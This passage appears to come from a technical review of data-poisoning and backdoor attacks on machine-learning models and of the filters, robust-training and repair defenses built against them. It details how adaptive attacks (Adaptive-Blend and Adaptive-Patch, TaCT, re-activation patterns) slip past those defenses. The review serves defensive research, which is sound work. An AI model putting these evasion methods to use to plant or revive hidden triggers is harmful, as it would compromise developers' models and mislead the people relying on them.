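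They also doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, since even a perfect model of the clean data leaves an attacker room to skew its statistics. Part of the damage comes from ordinary training, which minimizes a loss with no upper limit, so a few badly fitted points can outweigh many well-fitted ones. If a defender could instead directly minimize the number of mistakes, an attacker who controls a fraction *ε* of the training set could add at most *ε*/(1 − *ε*) to the error on the training data, or about 3.1 percentage points for 3% poison. The error on Enron rose by about 21 points. But minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, and a loss with an upper limit could give attackers a new way to lead training astray.

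### Regression defenses in 2026

Koh and colleagues singled out one new algorithm as promising, SEVER (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018), and suggested that someone attack it. SEVER scores each training point by how strongly and in what direction it pulls on the model during training. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) tested SEVER and two other defenses on regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. One of the two, TRIM, repeatedly selects the training points that the current model fits best and retrains on those. The other, Huber regression, limits the influence of points with large errors.

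The attacker in this study knew the training data and the model but not the defense. The attack balances damage against the risk of detection:

maximize *α* × (error on clean validation data) − (1 − *α*) × (detection risk).

The attacker considers only damage when *α* = 1 and gives more weight to stealth when *α* = 0.1. Detection risk is low for points about one typical error above or below the line that fits the clean data, because they are hard to tell from ordinary noise. Enough of them on the same side of the line can still shift the model.

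Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the defenses on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, at poisoning rates of up to 45%. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defenses led to worse predictions than using no defense. Even when the attacker made no attempt at stealth, some defenses helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%. The defenses generally did badly on small neural networks as well as on linear models.

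TRIM can fail when a large share of the training data is poisoned. In an artificial example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some of them at a poisoning rate of about 24%. By then the poisoned points have pulled the model so far toward them that clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones. Because TRIM keeps the points that fit the model best, it starts to keep poisoned points.

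Some of the harm may have come from the experimental settings. The defenses need an estimate of how much data to discard, and because the attacks used up to 45% poison, the researchers set the defenses to reject 40% of the points. When only 10% of the training set is poison, a defense with this setting discards clean points that make up at least 30% of the set, even if it finds all the poison. A better estimate might have reduced the harm.

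Of the three grades, this result comes closest to *failed on re-test*. The attacker didn't tailor the poison to SEVER, TRIM or Huber regression, and the experimenters chose a setting that may have hurt these defenses. The test was still harder than most re-tests because the attack was new and its stealth term targets an assumption that several defenses share, that poisoned points stand out by their large errors or strong pull on the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for one defense might do more damage, so their results probably understate what an informed attacker could achieve. The experiments don't refute SEVER's mathematical guarantee, but they suggest that real data and stealthy attackers usually violate its assumptions.

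The study also proposes a new defense, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects points that fall outside a band around that prediction. BayesClean did better than most of the older defenses when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues evaluated it with the same attack, which wasn't designed to evade it. The band also widens as more of the data is poisoned, because the poison makes the model less certain. An attacker who knew this could try to place damaging points just inside the wider band, much as Koh and colleagues placed points within the limits of the center-distance filter.

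## Attacks on filters that look for backdoor clusters inside the network

The filters that Koh and colleagues attacked compare training points by features fixed in advance, such as word counts. A defender who trains a neural network can instead compare points by the network's latent representations, which reflect the differences it has learned matter for the task. Four well-known backdoor filters work this way: Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, both from 2018, and SCAn and SPECTRE, both from 2021.

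All four assume that the poisoned and clean examples in a class form separate groups in the network's latent representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. For example, suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes with a small mark in the corner to the training data and labels them "bird". The trained model recognizes real birds by their shape and the planes by the mark, so the latent representations of the "bird" class may split into two groups. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data, looks for such a split in every class, deletes the suspicious group, and trains a new model on the rest.

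They suggest two reasons why the split appears. The trigger may have to produce a very strong signal inside the model to override everything else in the picture. Recognizing the trigger is also a separate and easier task than recognizing birds, so training does little to make the model mix the two.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the trigger outweighs the rest of the image. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with marked images from a single class, and these images made up 0.5% of the training data. The trigger then worked on more than half of the marked images from all classes. When they pasted it onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the model assigned 98.7% of them to the attacker's class.

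### The first two filters

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most. Call the representation of example *i* *R*(*x_i*), the class average *R̄*, and that direction *v*. The outlier score is

*τ_i* = ((*R*(*x_i*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

The defender sets an upper limit *ε* on the amount of poison, removes 1.5 times that amount from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains.

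The direction *v* should point toward the poison because a second group adds variance. If a share *ε* of the class is poison, and the two groups' averages are a distance *d* apart, the poison adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² to the variance along the line between them. Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates nearly all the poison from the clean examples when

*d*² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*,

where *σ*² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, *d* has to be about 11*σ*, and with 1% it has to be about 24*σ*. They didn't try to find the smallest possible constant, so the filter may work with smaller gaps. But the condition gets harder to meet as the attacker uses less poison.

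They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with mislabeled images marked with a single colored pixel, an X, or an L. They used 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case on their main network, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. They didn't test an adaptive attack.

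*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed Activation Clustering the same month. The method compresses each representation to ten numbers and divides each class into two clusters. It always produces two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poison. The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it classifies the removed examples. If it classifies examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster is probably poison. A quicker check is to compare the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly while poison formed a small cluster.

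Chen and colleagues tested their defense on handwritten digits with a few inverted pixels, stop signs with a sticky note, and positive film reviews that ended in a made-up signature. The attacker mislabeled all of these. Detection was close to perfect when poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent" the defense within the same threat model, even for an attacker who knows about it, but they didn't test such an attack.

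### An attacker who trains the model

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training. The attacker trains the model together with a discriminator, a small second network that sees only latent representations and guesses which ones come from triggered inputs. The model's training objective is to

minimize (classification loss) − *λ* × (discriminator's loss),

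while the discriminator tries to reduce its own loss. The model therefore learns to classify accurately and also to make the discriminator guess badly. A larger *λ* puts more weight on hiding the difference.

Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of the training images and compared their attack with ordinary training on poisoned data. They tested two networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering and retraining.

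| Network and dataset | Spectral Signatures, ordinary training | Spectral Signatures, hidden backdoor | Activation Clustering, ordinary training | Activation Clustering, hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |

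Against the hidden backdoor, Spectral Signatures left between 47% and 69% of the poisoned images in the data. In three of the four cases, deleting the same number of images at random from the target class would have removed more of them. For Activation Clustering, Tan and Shokri even assumed that the defender would delete the right cluster.

The attack defeated both filters only under a stronger threat model, in which the attacker trains the model. The filters' designers had assumed that the victim does. A victim who has the training data can simply train a fresh model on it and run the filter on that model. The filter should then work, as it did in the columns for ordinary training, because the attack hides the backdoor in the attacker's model and doesn't disguise the poisoned images themselves. The attack matters most to a defender who relies on the supplied model to check the data.

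### A trigger that works on one class

TaCT, an attack by Tang and colleagues, again assumes that the attacker can only poison the training data. Its trigger works only on images from one source class. For example, it might make a face-recognition system identify one employee as the chief executive but have no effect on images of anyone else. The attacker adds mislabeled images from the source class that contain the trigger, along with correctly labeled images from other classes that contain the same trigger. The model then has to combine the trigger with other features of the image, which makes the latent representations of poisoned images more similar to those of clean ones.

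On GTSRB, 2% mislabeled images and 0.1% correctly labeled ones were enough for the attack. The trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. Tang and colleagues report that Activation Clustering could no longer distinguish the target class from untouched classes. The attack defeats Activation Clustering within its threat model, since Chen and colleagues defined a backdoor as moving inputs from a source class to a target class.

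The evidence against Spectral Signatures was weaker. Tang and colleagues argued that it is a special case of Activation Clustering and so must fail too, but they left out the results for lack of space. When Qi and colleagues later ran TaCT against Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 62.9% of the mislabeled images and the attack success rate stayed at 96.4%. On GTSRB, it removed 97.5% of them, so the two filters don't necessarily fail together, although it also discarded 17.8% of the clean data.

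### Two stronger filters

Tang and colleagues proposed SCAn as a defense against TaCT. SCAn treats each representation as the sum of an identity, shared by every member of a class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that the variation follows the same pattern in every class, for example that different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. The defender estimates this pattern from a small set of clean data, 1% to 10% the size of the training set, and then tests whether one identity or two fit each class better.

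This helps when two groups overlap. A clustering method that looks at only one class can't tell whether a wide spread comes from normal variation or from a second group, whereas SCAn uses the other classes as a baseline. Tang and colleagues tested it on traffic signs, faces, ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-10, and report that it detected both ordinary backdoors and TaCT. But SCAn still works only if the poisoned samples have a different identity from the clean samples in the same class.

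SPECTRE improves on Spectral Signatures when the clean data vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers. Among clean examples, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and are shifted by 5 in the second number. This raises the variance of the second number from 1 to about 2.2, still far below the first number's variance of 100. Spectral Signatures therefore scores examples by the first number, where the poisoned examples look normal.

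SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. The variances become 1 and about 2.2, and the poison now lies along the direction that varies most. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the mean and spread of the clean ones with statistical methods that tolerate some bad data. Using the spread of all the data would shrink the poisoned direction along with the others.

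SPECTRE then scores each example by its position along the directions in which the rescaled data still varies unusually widely. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyzes the extreme case that uses only the direction with the most variation, where the score is the Spectral Signatures score computed on the rescaled data.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested their filter, SPECTRE, on benchmark backdoor attacks. They claim that it completely removes the backdoor whenever those attacks succeed, even when earlier filters could not find the poison. Taken literally, this claim covers existing attacks and does not address what an attacker who knows about the filter could do.

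### A poison-only attack on all four

In a paper at the AI conference ICLR in 2023, Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the data could prevent the separation that all four filters look for. Like TaCT, their attacks include some triggered images with correct labels, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the class. But these images come from all classes, and the backdoor works on images from any class.

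Correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor, because they teach the model to ignore the trigger. The attacker compensates by using weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger at test time. Varying the trigger also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a compact cluster. Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack. Adaptive-Blend mixes a faint image into the picture, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches.

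The main experiments compared these attacks with six existing ones on CIFAR-10. The six were BadNets, TaCT, Blend (the ordinary version of Adaptive-Blend), ISSBA and Dynamic (which both vary the trigger from image to image), and a clean-label attack. Each attack planted its backdoor with 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set. The adaptive attacks also added 150 or 300 correctly labeled images with triggers. The table gives the ASR after filtering and retraining.

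| Attack | No defense | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
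| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

The results for SPECTRE changed most. It removed 96.4% to 100% of the poison from the six existing attacks, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and none from Adaptive-Patch. Without a defense, models poisoned by either adaptive attack had a clean accuracy of about 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the backdoor.

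Qi and colleagues consider a filter defeated when the attack success rate stays above 20% after filtering. By this standard, both adaptive attacks defeated all four filters. Any threshold between 8% and 32% would give the same result, because no success rate in the table after filtering falls in that range.

Three of the four filters had already failed against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Spectral Signatures failed against four of the six existing attacks, Activation Clustering against five, and SCAn against three. The results are averages over three runs, and some probably combine complete successes with complete failures. For example, SCAn removed 66.7% of the clean-label poison on average, as it would have if it had removed all of it in two runs and none in the third.

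Part of the reason is that 150 images are only about 3% of the target class, much less than in the original tests. With so little poison, the largest split in a class may well be some natural difference between clean images, and then neither cluster isolates the poison. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images, the share that Activation Clustering removed rose from 0% to 85.3% for Blend, from 30.6% to 95.7% for Dynamic and from 33.3% to 100% for the clean-label attack. It still found none of the ISSBA poison.

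A higher poisoning rate doesn't always help the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have no visible trigger and correct labels. In its test of Spectral Signatures, 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The experimenters gave the filter the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images there, but for most pairs of classes it flagged none of the 100 poisoned ones.

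### What made the attack work, and where it stopped working

To check whether using less poison was enough to evade SPECTRE, Qi and colleagues reduced ordinary Blend to 50 poisoned images. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them and cut the ASR to 8.7%. They also gave the existing attacks 300 poisoned images, matching the total in Adaptive-Blend, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% each time. So neither the amount of poison nor the extra images explains the result.

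Both parts of the attack mattered. With varied triggers but no correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, and the ASR fell to 9.1%. With the correctly labeled images but an ordinary trigger, the attack reached an ASR of only 52.1% even without a defense, and SPECTRE reduced that to 32.5%.

The experimenters also gave the defenses some help. They set Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE to remove 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned, though a real defender wouldn't know how many were poisoned. They trained models with and without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping images, and reported whichever result was better for the defense.

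The adaptive attacks lose much of their stealth when the attacker uses about 1,000 mislabeled images, or 2% of the training set, because the model then learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labeled images. The filters are still inadequate, since an attacker who can use 1,000 images can choose to use only 150, and a defense that claims to withstand poisoning rates up to 2% must also work at 0.3%.

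On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from their adaptive counterparts, much as on CIFAR-10. The results on GTSRB are less clear. SPECTRE again removed none of the adaptive poison, but it also missed all the poison from Blend, Dynamic and TaCT. It did remove all the poison from BadNets, so only its failure against Adaptive-Patch can be attributed to the adaptive design. Spectral Signatures, an older and simpler method, removed 74.4% of Adaptive-Patch's poison on GTSRB, along with about a quarter of the clean data.

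The choice of network also affected how well Spectral Signatures worked. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, it removed 59.3% of the poison for Adaptive-Blend and 53.3% for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 13.3% and 10.0% on the main network. The other three filters still removed none.

These attacks defeat Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SCAn within their threat models. The attacker changes only training data, as the designers of all three defenses assumed, and Tang and colleagues explicitly allowed for an attacker who knows the defense. The narrow claim that SPECTRE stops benchmark attacks held up on CIFAR-10, where it stopped all six. But the attacks discussed here refute the broader claim that SPECTRE stops poison-only backdoors in general, which is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

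Latent representations may still help defenders find poison despite these attacks. When Qi and colleagues used labels marking which images were poisoned to find the boundary that best separated them from clean images, the two groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks but still differed. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better filter might find some of the remaining difference. Qi and colleagues leave open whether a poison-only attacker could remove the difference completely. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable under certain assumptions.

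Other kinds of defense still worked against the attacks in some cases. Neural Cleanse, which searches the trained model for a trigger, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend at 72.4%. STRIP, which screens inputs by superimposing other images on them, caught 99.9% of inputs with Adaptive-Patch's usual trigger. When the attack used a different trigger at test time, STRIP caught 70.0%, and the ASR was 86.5%.

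### Later filters

Researchers have responded mainly by looking for other signs of poison. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) proposes a filter that checks how stable a model's predictions are when the defender multiplies an image's pixel values. It also criticizes Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE for requiring an upper limit on the amount of poison, which defenders seldom know. Other filters include Cognitive Distillation (2023), which finds the smallest part of an input that preserves the model's output, and ASSET (2023), which trains a model to separate clean from poisoned data and automatically determines how much to remove.

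MeCa did well against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, but in an easier test than the original one. Pu and colleagues used versions of the attacks that were much weaker than the originals even without a defense, and their poisoning rates were well above the point where the attacks start to lose their stealth. MeCa doesn't look for latent clusters, so it may not benefit from more poison the way cluster-based filters do. Still, its results at those rates are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who uses 150 images.

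Researchers still use the older filters in new settings. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on attacks against dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE's accuracy at identifying backdoor samples never exceeded 50% on one of the datasets, even though the experimenters gave it the class to search. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes Spectral Signatures for models that process computer code. The attacks it studies reached a 100% attack success rate with a poisoning rate as low as 1%.

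In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite the earlier breaks by Tan and Shokri and by Qi and colleagues as evidence that attackers can hide whatever difference a filter measures. They look instead for something an attacker can't hide without weakening the attack. They argue that a small amount of poison needs a strong combined influence on training, so the same pattern has to recur in many examples. For instance, if an attacker attaches one phrase to many unrelated pictures, the texts will be similar but the images won't.

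TraceGuard filters collections of paired images and text before training. It compares examples using existing image and text models, so the defender doesn't have to inspect the representations of a model trained on the poison. It uses six measurements to find repeated phrases and pairs whose neighbors among the images differ from their neighbors among the texts. It combines these measurements into several rankings and removes examples that come near the top of more than one. It uses the data to estimate how much to remove, so the defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate.

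Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 configurations, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after training on the filtered data. These experiments used image-text models, so they don't show how well the approach would work against Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch on an image classifier.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who had complete knowledge of TraceGuard, and report that some escaped detection. They expect successful poison to stand out on TraceGuard's measurements, but they describe this central idea as an empirical prediction and don't guarantee it. An attack has to influence training to work, but that influence doesn't have to show up in the six things TraceGuard measures.

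## Attacks on robust training and backdoor removal

Attackers have defeated filters, defenses that change the training procedure, and defenses that repair a finished model. The results for repair are harder to interpret than those for filters because a repaired model may still contain a backdoor that the original trigger no longer activates.

### Training against homemade poison

In adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2021) adapted this to poisoning. For each batch of training images, the developer sets aside some to stand in for the attacker's targets and slightly alters the rest so that training on them would make the model misclassify those targets. The developer then trains the model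 on the whole batch with its existing labels. The defense assumes that a model trained this way will also resist a real attacker's poison, as long as the attacker changes no pixel by more than a limit the developer chose in advance.

The developer can make this poison with any known attack. One of the strongest is gradient matching, which alters training images so that training on them moves the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target image with the attacker's label would. Geiping and colleagues tested the defense when the developer trained against the same attack the attacker used and when the developer always trained against gradient matching. Each figure is an average over 20 trials.

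| Attack | What the developer trains | ASR without defense | Trained against the same attack | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole model | 69.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gradient matching | Whole model | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing model | 80.0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15.0% | 0% |
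| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

With only 20 trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. Protection also depended heavily on how much of each batch the developer poisoned. Against Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target's latent representation with poison, the ASR was 90% when the developer poisoned a quarter of the batch, 70% at half and 10% at three quarters. At three quarters, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6% and training took 40 minutes instead of eight.

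Visible triggers were harder to stop. When the attacker put a tiny Firefox logo on 5% of the training images, the ASR was 79.7% without a defense. Training against patches of random noise reduced it only to 66.1%, while training against patches cut from other training images reduced it to 25.6%. The developer therefore has to guess roughly what kind of trigger the attacker will use.

Geiping and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defense, the network and the training settings, but can't predict random choices such as the order of the data. Poison prepared on an ordinary surrogate model failed, but they note that almost any change to training, even a different learning rate, would also make it fail. They therefore let the attacker train the surrogate with the same defense and settings, and used this adaptive attack in the tests above wherever they could. They also tried applying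 the defense's alterations while optimizing the poison, but this weakened the attack because the added randomness hid which way the poison should change, a problem called gradient masking.

They thought a better adaptive attack might be hard to build because the defense changes the model's latent representations. In an ordinary model, poison can surround the target and pull it into the attacker's class. In the defended model, the poison no longer gathers around the target, and if a poisoned image does get close, the model assigns it the target's true class. This explains why existing kinds of attack fail, but someone might find another kind that works. Similarly, gradient masking shows only that one method of optimizing the poison got stuck. It also made several defenses against adversarial examples seem strong until attackers found a way around it.

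### Dropping isolated examples

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that most images in a gradient-matching attack contribute nothing. They tested subsets of 500 poisoned images, and about 8% of the images were enough for the attack to succeed on a model trained from scratch. These images push the model in directions that differ from those of the rest of their class and from one another.

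Their defense, EPIC, assumes that effective poison is always isolated like this. After a few passes over the data, it compares the images in each class by their gradients, the directions in which they push the model. It chooses a set of representative images, matches every image to the nearest representative, and drops any representative matched only to itself. It repeats this throughout training.

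On CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% across 100 poisoned datasets, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. It reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, from 78.5% to 11.6%. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with EPIC proceeds much as it would on the full data. This theorem is about the model's usefulness and does not guarantee protection against poison.

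Yang and colleagues include an attacker who knows the defense in their threat model, but they didn't test one. For gradient matching, they used poisoned datasets already published by the attack's designers, so the poison couldn't have been adapted to EPIC. They write that an adaptive attacker would have to make effective poison that clusters, which is how Koh and colleagues got past the nearest-neighbor filter. This is harder against EPIC because the poison would have to stay clustered as the model changes. Yang and colleagues expect this to take too much computing power and perhaps to weaken the attack, but they suggest that an attacker might do better by choosing the starting images carefully.

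Yang and colleagues also re-tested the defense by Geiping and colleagues against ordinary gradient matching. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defense, 35% at the defense's weakest setting, 10% at the middle one and never at the strongest. This test used 40 passes over the data because they found the defense too slow for the usual 200. In their main experiments, the longer schedule raised the attack's success rate on undefended models from 25% to 45%, so the strongest setting may be less secure in ordinary use than these results suggest.

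### Unlearning whatever the model learns first

Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) assumes that a model learns a backdoor much faster than its main task. Xu and Koffas (2025) explain in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that the developer holds the training loss near a threshold, marks the images with the lowest loss as poison, and then trains the model to unlearn them.

The slow-learning attack by Gao and colleagues violated this assumption and got past Anti-Backdoor Learning at most trigger strengths. The attacker only poisoned data, so the attack falls within the defense's threat model.

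### Repairing a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't retrain it from scratch, but it may have a few thousand clean examples. Repair defenses use these to remove a backdoor, and some look for it first. They differ mainly in which signs of a backdoor they rely on.

| Defense | How it repairs the model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Trains further on clean data | New training overwrites the backdoor |
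| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons, then fine-tunes | Backdoor neurons stay inactive on clean inputs |
| ANP | Removes neurons | Disturbing the weights exposes backdoor neurons |
| CLP | Removes neurons, without any data | Backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to changes in the input |
| NAD | Distillation: trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | The copy is clean enough to act as teacher |
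| I-BAU | Trains on images altered to mislead the model | The alterations resemble the trigger |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes and shrinks very large weights | Backdoor neurons have large weights |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it | The reconstruction is accurate |

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning removes backdoors when the attacker poisons little of the training data. They planted four existing backdoors in CIFAR-10 models at poisoning rates from 20% down to 0.5%. At high rates, retraining only the last layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 89.9% with no defense, 90.9% after retraining the last layer, and 74.4% after fine-tuning the whole model.

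When there is a lot of poison, its latent representations are far from those of real members of the target class, so the last layer can learn to treat them differently. With less poison, the two sets of representations mix, which makes it harder to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning or to filter out the poison by clustering. Under the usual grading, plain fine-tuning counts as having failed on re-test, because Min and colleagues used existing attacks. The failure is still serious, since any attacker can use less poison.

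They responded with Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which gives the last layer new random weights and then forces the new weights *w* away from the old ones, *w*_old, while fine-tuning the whole model:

minimize (classification loss) + *α*⟨*w*, *w*_old⟩, with the length of *w* held equal to that of *w*_old.

The inner product ⟨*w*, *w*_old⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and *α* controls how strongly the defense penalizes this. Changing the last layer's weights requires different representations from the earlier layers, so the penalty changes those layers too. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST reduced the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5%.

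The adaptive test in this paper used Adaptive-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues, and FST reduced its success rate from 83.0% to 1.4%. The attack is relevant because it mixes poisoned and clean representations, the condition that had defeated plain fine-tuning. But Qi and colleagues built it to evade filters, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker who knows how FST changes the last layer could design a backdoor that survives the change.

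### Suppressed or removed?

Papers on repair usually measure the attack success rate, which is how often the original trigger still works. A low rate is evidence that this trigger does not currently work on the repaired model. Many papers also claim or imply that the backdoor is gone. Supporting that stronger claim requires showing that the repaired model is no easier to attack than a similar model that never had a backdoor.

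Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first looked for traces of the backdoor inside repaired models. They found the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured the similarity *S* of their activity in different models on the same triggered images. Their score is the average, over the layers of the network, of

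(*S*(repaired, backdoored) − *S*(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − *S*(clean, backdoored)).

A clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. For example, if the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.9 and the clean model's is 0.4, the score is about 0.83. Many repaired models scored high even though the trigger had almost stopped working. FST's scores were notably high, perhaps because replacing the last layer disconnects the backdoor's internal signal from the output without erasing that signal.

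Zhu and colleagues then tried to bring the backdoors back by adding a faint pattern to the original trigger. The same pattern has to work on every image and can change each pixel by at most 5% of its range. In the white-box version, the attacker can see the repaired model's parameters, while in the query version they can only submit images and see the model's scores, up to 10,000 times per image. The table gives the average ASR over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the average was 98.3%. SAU, like I-BAU, uses a procedure similar to adversarial training.

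| Repair | Original trigger | White-box re-activation | Query re-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Neural Cleanse and NAD had already failed on re-test before the attacker changed anything. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors fully working, and the attack success rate stayed above 45% for three of them after NAD.

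The same method also works on models that never had a backdoor, so the high figures for the other four defenses do not by themselves show that it re-activated one. On clean CIFAR-10 models, it reached 85.0% in the white-box version and 57.0% in the query version. Against the four defenses, it averaged 92.2% and 58.5%, so most of the apparent re-activation on CIFAR-10 probably comes from ordinary adversarial examples. The evidence for re-activation is better on Tiny ImageNet, where the white-box attack reached 71.0% on repaired models and 39.8% on clean ones. Over all four combinations of dataset and network, the white-box attack averaged 79.3% on repaired models and 61.7% on clean ones.

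In a third version, the attacker builds similar repaired models and prepares the pattern on those. Zhu and colleagues report average ASRs of 70% to 99.5% against five of the defenses. Their figures for the sixth, FT-SAM, are identical to the white-box figures for I-BAU, so they were probably copied by mistake.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained repaired models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the original attack would have used 2,500 poisoned images and the retraining set fewer than 25. The attack success rate rose by about 82 percentage points on average in models repaired with ANP and 85 in those repaired with FST. It also rose quickly in models repaired with I-BAU,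 FT-SAM and BTI-DBF.

Clean models retrained in the same way kept a low ASR, so the few poisoned images weren't enough to create a new backdoor, and part of the old one must have survived the repair. The researchers also repaired models by training them on triggered images with correct labels. On the main CIFAR-10 network, the average ASR of these models rose from 1.3% to 2.2% after retraining. Real defenders don't know the trigger, but the result shows that a repair can withstand this kind of retraining.

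An attacker can't normally retrain someone else's model, but a company might restore the backdoor itself by fine-tuning a repaired model on pictures from its users. Min and colleagues also adapted the retraining attack to work without changing the deployed model. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each image, so that the repaired model responds as the retrained one would. This raised the ASR by about 66 points on average. A first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for fooling a thoroughly repaired model. With the penalty, the pattern had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger.

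The paper describes this as an attack that needs only queries, but preparing the pattern requires a retrained copy of the repaired model, and so apparently access to that model's parameters. Patterns prepared for one defense and used against others had an average attack success rate of 32.1%.

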